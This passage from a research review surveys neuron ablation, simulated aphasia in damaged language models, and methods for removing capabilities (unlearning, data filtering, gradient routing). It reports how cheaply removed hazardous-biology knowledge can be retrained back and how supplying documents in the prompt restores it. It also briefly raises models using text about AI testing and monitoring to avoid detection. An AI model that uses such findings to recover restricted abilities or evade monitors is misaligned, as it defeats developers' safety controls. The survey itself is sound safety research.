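Setting the activations to zero did much less damage, but the damage was still selective, since tasks in other domains lost less than one point. Han and colleagues prefer misleading activations because zero may be a value the neuron never normally takes, and the model might then fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Their choice makes sense for finding out what a neuron does, but deleting part of a model, as a developer might, is closer to setting it to zero.

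Larger lesions had more visible effects. Han and colleagues set the top 5% of one domain's neurons to zero and asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept indoors. The model got the physics right in broken grammar when its language neurons were zeroed, and wrote grammatical sentences that were wrong about rubber when its physical-reasoning neurons were. This looks like a double dissociation, though it rests on the answers to a single question.

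### Whether the questions created the pattern

Tasks in one domain might share neurons only because they share vocabulary, such as words for feelings in problems about people or words for materials in problems about physics. To check, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3 to 9% of the pairs in the three reasoning domains, where guessing would give 25%. It did worse than guessing because it tended to give the same answer to both problems in a pair, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

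GPT-2's neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Since GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words for feelings and materials, Han and colleagues conclude that the pattern in the larger models depends on their ability to solve the problems. This control is less decisive than it seems, because the scoring method picks out neurons that respond to the difference between two problems and change the answer. GPT-2 hardly reacts to that difference, so there were few such neurons to find.

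The researchers also compared the neurons with the text of the problems more directly. A program sorted the tasks into four groups, first by shared neurons and then by similarity of text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, sorting by neurons scored 0.78, and the best measure of textual similarity scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their texts would predict. But this effect was much smaller when the researchers compared the meanings of whole sentences than when they used simpler measures, so some of the overlap probably comes from subject matter or format. For instance, seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template.

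Han and colleagues also examined only the feed-forward neurons in each model, and only at the last point before the answer. They did not test the attention parts, which may divide differently.

### Understanding people and understanding hints

Earlier searches for separate reasoning systems had less success. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues identified units that language models need for language, but Han and colleagues describe that team's results for reasoning as mixed. AlKhamissi's team found no strong evidence of separate units for theory of mind, though they had very few test stories.

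Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tried again with 1,400 test items they generated with GPT-5. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a matching story, a bus company changes its timetable, but old printed copies are still in circulation. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a false belief. Units that respond differently to the two kinds of story may therefore support theory of mind.

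In each of 20 models, the researchers took the units that differed most, up to 1% of the total, as theory-of-mind units and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the units that differed least. Removing the theory-of-mind units harmed performance more than the control did, both on theory-of-mind tasks and on pragmatic tasks, which test whether a model understands what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. B.M. also had trouble with both kinds of task.

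Tsvilodub and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems about right. As they predicted, there was no clear loss on tests of grammar and basic sentence meaning. They also predicted a greater loss on pragmatic tasks, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. Only three of their eight ways of finding theory-of-mind units accounted for most of the result. The stories about what a speaker intends should have been especially relevant to pragmatic language, but the units found with them did not have the expected effect.

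In further tests on selected models, removing theory-of-mind units also made the models worse at keeping track of objects. This is not surprising, because predicting where someone will look for his keys requires remembering where he left them. But the result makes the units look less like a separate system for understanding minds.

These results are compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that language and social reasoning use different neurons, because the language tasks in that study covered only grammar and word meanings. Together, the findings suggest a division between grammar and social understanding, with pragmatic language on the social side. If so, a developer who removed a model's theory of mind might get a system that writes grammatical English but misses users' hints and mistakes their jokes for instructions.

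### Simulated aphasia

Several teams have damaged language models to see whether their language breaks down in the same ways as that of people with aphasia.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), Roll, Kries and colleagues set connections to zero in one part of one layer at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. Another AI model then checked the damaged models' answers for clinical symptoms of aphasia. Damage to the feed-forward parts tended to make the text vague, formulaic or irrelevant to the question, while damage to attention caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms.

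The effects also depended on which layers were damaged. Damage to the earliest layers made models leave out small grammatical words and word endings, and damage to fairly early layers often made the meaning of their output unclear. False starts and errors resembling slips in a word's sounds were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the layers. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

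Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 samples of human speech in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

| Symptom | Human samples | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Speech with little content | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Getting stuck in a repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some of the repetition arose because the researchers had the models always choose the most likely next word, which encourages loops. But the symptoms also combined differently in models than in humans. In a subset that human experts had checked, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template for a classic type of aphasia, while none of the 255 model samples did.

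Larger models were harder to damage. In a 7-billion-parameter model, disabling part of a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and clear symptoms appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. A developer who disables one part of a large model and sees no change can't conclude that the part was irrelevant, because other layers may perform the same function.

Models resemble patients more closely in which words are difficult for them. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the connections of LLaVA 1.6, a model that handles both pictures and text, and compared its naming of 175 pictures with that of 88 people with aphasia. The pictures that patients often got wrong, such as those of stethoscopes and microscopes, tended to be the ones the damaged model got wrong (correlation 0.50).

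Yang and colleagues also compared eight kinds of response picture by picture, and six showed a significant match. The two that did not were real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unlike the right one. The researchers had predicted both failures, because the model produces fragments of text and has no stage for assembling a word's sounds. But invented words that do sound like the right one showed a match, with a correlation of 0.35. Yang and colleagues suggest that these errors depend partly on how difficult a word's meaning is to retrieve.

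Excluding failures to answer, the patients' most common type of error never matched the model's, even on pictures that both found hard. The shared difficulties may be due more to the words than to the systems. People seldom say "stethoscope", for example, and it is probably less common than "cat" in a model's training text.

An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), used data from about 200 patients to predict the location of a person's brain damage from their errors. The researchers then applied this method to the errors of a damaged language model and compared the predicted brain damage with that of the five patients whose errors were most similar. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, the prediction matched these patients more closely than it matched randomly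 chosen patients. If error patterns made no difference, the figure should have been about 50%.

This is weak evidence that the model and the brain are organised alike. The prediction method was trained only on data from people, so it will predict a pattern of human brain damage from any set of errors. The researchers also chose the five patients because they made similar errors, and the method predicts similar damage for similar errors. A better match than chance may mostly show that the method works on people. Fridriksson and colleagues also say that a match does not imply a shared mechanism.

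### When the method supplies the categories

Other researchers have tried to produce two types of aphasia, Broca's, in which speech is halting, and Wernicke's, in which it is fluent but empty. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models further on transcripts from each group of patients and noted which components contributed most to learning each style. They then damaged up to 2% of the components, starting with those that contributed most.

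Targeted damage did more harm than damaging the same number of components at random. In an ordinary model, damage meant to imitate Broca's aphasia and damage meant to imitate Wernicke's lowered the overall score on a clinical test almost equally. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, the Wernicke damage lowered the score faster. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two types are more separable in such a model. But the score measures how severe an impairment is, so a faster fall does not show that the model lost a different ability. Their example answers look more like the two disorders, but a model that replies "Yes" to "How are you today?" could have many things wrong with it.

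*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) shows the risk of building human categories into the search. It describes a classifier that learned from patients' transcripts to label a text as normal speech, one of three classes of aphasia, or a machine failure. The researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They then disabled attention heads, the separate components within attention, until the classifier gave a model's answer the label they wanted. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models.

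The damaged models then answered other questions, and only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia, Broca's or Wernicke's. The models had become worse at language in general. Their median score on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4. The lesions for the two types also overlapped heavily. In a typical pair, the larger lesion included more than half of the heads in the smaller one.

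The search found ways to make one answer look like Broca's aphasia, but it did not find a part of the model whose loss reliably causes it. Plunkett and Bandelow's search through thousands of damaged networks had a similar problem. A search that continues until a classifier detects a human disorder will usually end with something that resembles one. If models naturally break down along other lines, the classifier can only label those failures "machine failure", a category it learned from only 259 examples.

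The same researchers had more success with a method that removes nothing from the model. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it read patients' speech and when it read healthy people's speech, then added that difference to its activations as it wrote. At least one of two experts recognised the intended type in nearly two-thirds of the ungarbled answers to new questions. This may show only that the models can imitate the way patients talk, as an actor without brain damage can.

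### Are brains the wrong guide?

In 2022 Dobs and colleagues reported that image-recognition networks trained on both faces and objects had formed two largely separate sets of units, one for faces and one for objects, without being designed to. The division seen in PS and WJ therefore probably doesn't require anything unique to brains.

Han and colleagues' results extend the point to reasoning. A language model has no arteries or ancestors, and it does not save energy by keeping most of its neurons quiet. If it still keeps grammar, arithmetic and physics mostly apart, the division does not require those features of brains. Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes it. When a network learns something new with neurons that already do another job, the learning can damage the earlier ability, and using separate neurons reduces that risk. Their experiments don't test this explanation,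 but it would apply to any general learner.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the models may have picked up the division from human writing, in which arithmetic, physics and gossip tend to appear in different places. Second, Han and colleagues chose tasks to represent four human brain networks. Sorting the tasks by shared neurons largely recovered those four groups, which it could have failed to do, but the experiment included few tasks that people and machines might be expected to group differently. It would be more surprising if a model divided up chess, cookery and contract law as people do.

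Human dissociations are a reasonable guide to which broad abilities might be separable in a language model, but the aphasia studies show that they poorly predict how a damaged model will fail. Both conclusions fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that familiarity is a matter of degree. I think the strong view, that we can learn nothing about AI from human dissociations, no longer looks right for language models.

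### Why separate neurons do not guarantee a clean removal

To the extent that abilities rely on separate neurons, a developer could delete the ones for an unwanted ability and keep the rest, but the damage to other abilities depends on how many are deleted. In Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons for a task lowered scores by an average of 18.3 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.0 points elsewhere. Disrupting the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points in the domain and 16.6 points elsewhere. The loss within the domain more than doubled, while the loss outside it grew about eightfold. The most specialised neurons carry only part of an ability, and the rest depends on neurons that other abilities also use.

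Han and colleagues' scoring method may also miss much of what the domains share. It multiplies a neuron's influence by the difference between its activations on two problems, so a neuron equally active on both scores zero, however much the model relies on it. Neurons that maintain a representation of the question or keep the steps of a solution in order could easily fall into this group. In people, the multiple-demand network helps with many kinds of difficult task, but Han and colleagues used it to represent formal reasoning alone. Finding separate neurons for arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out a shared capacity that arithmetic, engineering and deception all use.

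The tests also required an immediate answer. A model that can write out its reasoning first has more chances to compensate for a missing part. It might predict what someone will do by applying explicit rules to a description of their past behaviour, much as B.M. did with the story about Simon and Jim.

Finally, many restricted designs need a finer division than the one between grammar and physics. A developer who wants a model that knows biology but not virology has to separate two neighbouring subjects, and none of these studies tested that. The closest evidence comes from tasks in the same domain, which shared the most neurons. Disrupting the neurons for one task harmed other tasks in that domain far more than it harmed tasks in other domains.

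## Whether an AI can be trained without an ability

Since 2025 several teams have tried to build models that lack knowledge of one subject but have knowledge of closely related ones, a finer separation than the ablation experiments tested. Most of these teams trained their models from scratch, so their results also show how normally a general model's other abilities develop when one subject is missing from its training.

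### Three ways to create a gap

All the methods first divide the training material into a forget domain, which the model should lack, and a retain domain, which it should keep. They differ in when they act.

In unlearning, developers first train a model on everything, then train it a little more so that it forgets one domain and retains another. A common version, called RMU, aims to make text from the forget domain produce meaningless activity inside the network without changing the activity that text from the retain domain produces.

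Data filtering is meant to prevent the knowledge from ever forming. Developers sort the training material with a program called a classifier, remove whatever it assigns to the forget domain, and train a new model on the rest.

Unlearning resembles brain damage in an adult, and filtering resembles blindness from birth, but gradient routing has no real human counterpart. Developers set aside a small part of the network before training. During training, text from the domain to be forgotten changes only that part, which the developers delete afterward. It is as if everything a child learned about faces had gone into one piece of brain tissue that a surgeon could later remove.

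### Removing medicine and keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

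They compared two kinds of filter. Document filtering leaves out every page that the classifier labels as medical. Token filtering works on tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. It hides only the medical ones, so the model can still learn about greenhouses from a page that also mentions food poisoning. Rathi and Radford had reason to think that brief medical passages in other pages matter, because OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

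Their main measure is the compute slowdown. If a filtered model needs 7,000 hours of training to reach the same average error on medical text that an ordinary model reaches in one hour, its slowdown is 7,000. For the largest models, the slowdown on medicine was more than 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. After 7,000 hours, a model with a slowdown of 30 would be as good at medical text as an ordinary model after about 230 hours.

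The slowdown is less dramatic than it sounds, as these invented errors also show. Models learn quickly at first and slowly later, so a filtered model's error can be only 50% higher than an unfiltered model's even when it is thousands of times behind in training.

Exam scores are easier to interpret. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. In a free-form answer, one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. The loss was narrow even though medicine and biology are closely related, but an ordinary model of this size knows only a modest amount of medicine to begin with.

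If a subject is filtered out of a model's training data, the model might not recognise it well enough to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones.

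*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a subject closer to the real concern, biological threats. The team filtered related text out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed between 8 and 9% of documents, and they found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a problem with the standard test of this knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they had models rate each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

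### Whether larger models have larger gaps

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size. They always compared a filtered model with an ordinary model of the same size. Ordinary models also improve as they grow, so a greater slowdown does not mean that a larger filtered model knows less medicine than a smaller one.

Research on proteins shows the difference. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins in their training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. The table shows how much the correlation between their predictions and laboratory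 measurements rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Type of protein | Gain for ordinary models | Gain for models trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models improved as much as the ordinary ones on other proteins and about a third as much on viral proteins. This is a clear dissociation, and it widened with model size. But larger filtered models were still better at the viral task than smaller ones, so a developer cannot assume that a filtered model will continue to lack the ability when it is made larger.

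In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar widening in language models and suggest a reason for it. Much of what a small model learns from any subject is general, such as how sentences work, and it can learn that from other text. A larger model learns more of what is specific to the subject, which a filtered model can't learn elsewhere.

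### Keeping unwanted knowledge in its own part of the network

Filtering depends on accurate labels, but labeling is never perfect. An encyclopedia article about a drug or a coral reef contains some biology however it is labeled. Gradient routing is meant to tolerate labeling errors better than filtering does.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version called selective gradient masking, in which the label on a text determined which parts of the model the text could change during training. They first removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, then biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, the set-aside part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer.

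| Label on the text | Parts of the network in use | Parts the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Only the set-aside part |
| Clearly not biology | All except the set-aside part | Only the rest of the network |
| No label | All | All |

The second row prepares the model for the deletion, because it has to learn other subjects without help from the part it will lose.

Shilov and colleagues compared gradient masking with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model trained with gradient masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. Masking reduced its performance on general subjects only slightly, to that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

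The filtered models had no such drawback. Both did slightly better on general subjects than the ordinary model, because all their training was on other articles. Hughes and colleagues found no support for the idea that savants gain in a similar way from neglecting the social world, but when a model's amount of training is fixed, removing some articles leaves more training for the rest.

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled in one run of the Spanish experiment. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Most of the effect of the unlabelled text had gone into the set-aside part, apparently because that part had already begun to specialise. Leakage into the rest of the model decreased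 as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues gave each of four restricted subjects its own removable module: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. A company could then train one model and switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and the cybersecurity module for a bank. The separation is looser than in Shilov and colleagues' method because text on a restricted subject also changed the shared part of the network about half the time.

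Roland and colleagues scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary model partway through training. A score of 0.6 on virology means that the model is as good at virology as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. When every text had a label, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. When only half the texts had labels, models scored 0.60 on the removed subjects after a module was removed and 0.85 after filtering, so filtering had achieved little.

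Roland and colleagues repeated the fully labelled experiment in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap on removed subjects widened, while performance on retained subjects stayed close to normal, except that the largest model with modules did unexpectedly well on virology, a retained subject. They attribute this to their training settings, but they trained each of the two largest sizes only once, so the trend is least certain for the largest models, where it matters most. They also warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, there may be no method that can separate them.

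### Separating knowledge in a finished model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most developers would rather alter one they already have. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to move knowledge within a trained mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts.

1. They copied the experts that were most active on hazardous text, compared with general text, and added the copies to the model.
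2. They trained the model further. Hazardous text changed only the new experts, and general text changed only the original ones.
3. They deleted the new experts and used a small amount of unlearning on what remained.

The test used three models, two of which have 26 and 35 billion parameters, so it is by far the largest test of a removable part. The figures below are for hazardous biology in the 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5.

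| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| With the new experts in place | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| With the new experts deleted | 32.4% | 77.2% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise that deleting the experts lowered the biology score by 48.4 points and the general score by less than 3. These are the differences between the last two rows. Compared with the original model, the general score fell by 5.2 points. The separation into experts was also incomplete, since the model without the new experts still scored 62.9% on hazardous biology before the final unlearning step.

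The final score of 32.4% is suspiciously low, because a model that lacked only the relevant knowledge could have scored 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer. The unlearning step probably disrupted the model's way of answering such questions as well as its knowledge.

Most of the loss in general knowledge was in subjects close to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the general test but accounted for 57 to 75% of the loss, depending on the model. In Intern-S2, another of the three models, the version without the new experts scored 68.2% on these subjects, while a version with only unlearning scored 85.8%. On all other subjects, the two versions scored 83.2% and 84.2%, respectively.

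Unlearning alone therefore looks more selective. Jin and colleagues think this is because it suppresses the answers to one test and leaves the related knowledge in place. A method that causes only a small loss in neighbouring subjects may have removed very little.

### How long the gap lasts

Relearning is a good way to tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, as it was in research on covert face recognition. Models relearn quickly after unlearning. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model that had undergone unlearning matched an ordinary one at biology after 13 million tokens of further training on it. The model trained with gradient masking and the one trained on strictly filtered data each needed 92 million. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best unlearning methods.

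Unlearned knowledge can return by accident. Jin and colleagues gave their models a standard round of further training on data with the life-science material removed. The hazardous biology score of a Qwen3.5 model that had undergone only unlearning rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. With their own method, the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% when the removable experts were put back for the training and taken out again afterwards. It reached 63.0% when the experts were deleted before the training, as they would be for anyone who downloads a released model and trains it further.

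Filtering lasts longer, but even at ten times the cost, undoing it is still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance on viral proteins for less than 80 dollars of computing. They estimate that undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already had suitable material and the skill to use it. Filtering therefore protects much better against accidental recovery than against a determined person who can obtain the model.

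Larger models may cost more to retrain. In the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, larger models needed more retraining, both in dollars and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford, however, found that larger language models needed a smaller share. The two kinds of model may differ, or the results may conflict because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

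### Working out what developers left out

A model can still learn a fact when every statement of it has been removed from the training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, none of which gave the city's real name. Afterwards the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning.

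The same team tested less familiar patterns. Models could use the results of individual coin tosses to report how biased a coin was, and pairs of numbers to state the rule that turned the first number into the second. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but performance was unreliable, especially on complex patterns.

Treutlein and colleagues compare the unnamed city to a dangerous fact that developers have censored. The comparison is loose because GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to infer which city the label referred to, while a model without virology would also have to learn the missing material. The clues were also unusually plentiful, with about 5,000 training examples for each city. Hints about a censored fact may be much sparser in ordinary training text.

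Other researchers got less worrying results. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could combine several facts from their training into a new one. The models were poor at this, even when the facts had appeared close together in training. Hu and colleagues traced the problem to difficulty retrieving the facts, and training on examples of the reasoning did not help much.

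The two findings are compatible, since spotting one pattern behind thousands of examples is a different task from joining two facts that a model has learned separately. As further evidence of the first skill, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites models that were trained to behave in a certain way and could then describe that behaviour. But the models in the 2024 experiments are far weaker than today's, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model could infer, particularly if it can reason at length before answering.

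How easily a model can reconstruct what it wasn't taught also depends a good deal on the subject. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some families of viruses out of the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families and did not readily make up for the gap with what they had learned from the others. Such details, like the colour of a school bus, may be hard to infer from other knowledge. General principles of biology should be easier to reconstruct, because much other material depends on them.

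Training a filtered model on false information may not reduce its knowledge further. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training data of filtered models, hoping to make them even less knowledgeable, but the models' test scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar with biological ideas, which helped them guess.

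### Supplying the missing material later

A model can use a fact it never learned if the prompt includes it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a research paper. Their filtered models did well when given the summary first. Filtering had removed knowledge of the subject but left the ability to read a passage and use it.

This is a serious limit for an AI agent that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if material is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the agent's help. I find this only partly reassuring, because an agent can read and combine far more documents than most people have the patience for.

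Unlearning was better than filtering on this test. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to the domain it is meant to forget, left models unable to answer many of the questions even when given the summary. Combining it with filtering therefore gives some protection that neither provides alone.

The same limit could be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. The company could give approved researchers a database on the missing subject and leave everyone else with only the filtered model. Rathi and Radford also argue that a filtered model would have to do much of its reasoning about the missing subject in writing, which would give monitoring systems more to examine.

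### Fields of knowledge and kinds of ability

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a 37.5-million-parameter model trained only on 60,000 computer-generated problems about how shafts bend, bear stress and wear out. The approach takes its name from monotropism, a theory that autistic people concentrate their attention on a few interests. On new problems of the same kind, all the model's answers passed automatic checks of their structure and numbers. When the researchers asked it about history or literature, it produced repetitive nonsense.

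Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that such specialisation makes a model more reliable, but they did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model trained on the same problems. The same program produced the training and test problems, and no engineer judged the answers. Mini-Enedina could neither talk anyone into approving a bad design nor plan the transit system in Kumar and Garrabrant's example. It is evidence for something few people doubted, that a narrow model can do a narrow job.

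The other experiments used more general models and removed a field of knowledge or a language. Apart from Jin and colleagues' models, the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. No published experiment appears to have trained a capable model without planning, persuasion or theory of mind. The closest evidence is from the ablation studies, where disrupting the neurons linked to social reasoning left most of it intact.

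Rathi and Radford acknowledge part of this gap, noting that existing tests mostly measure whether a model has lost knowledge, not whether it has lost the ability to do something. They expect filtering to work for other targets but did not test this. One such target is text about how developers test and monitor AI, which a model might use to avoid detection.

Removing an ability is likely to be harder, because developers have to decide which text teaches it. A classifier can recognise a page about medicine from its vocabulary, but people can learn to persuade from novels, advertisements, court reports and ordinary arguments, few of which mention persuasion. Rathi and Radford point out that even their medical classifier looks for text about medicine, which is not always the text that gives a model the ability.

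A small experiment by Roland and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to predict text about a topic left out of its training data. They trained a model with 26 million parameters on children's stories, leaving out certain topics, including deadlines. The model still predicted stories about deadlines as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training. Stories about deadlines have much the same sentences, characters and plots as other stories, so the model had learned most of what it needed from the rest. Text about what people believe and want probably overlaps with other text at least as much.
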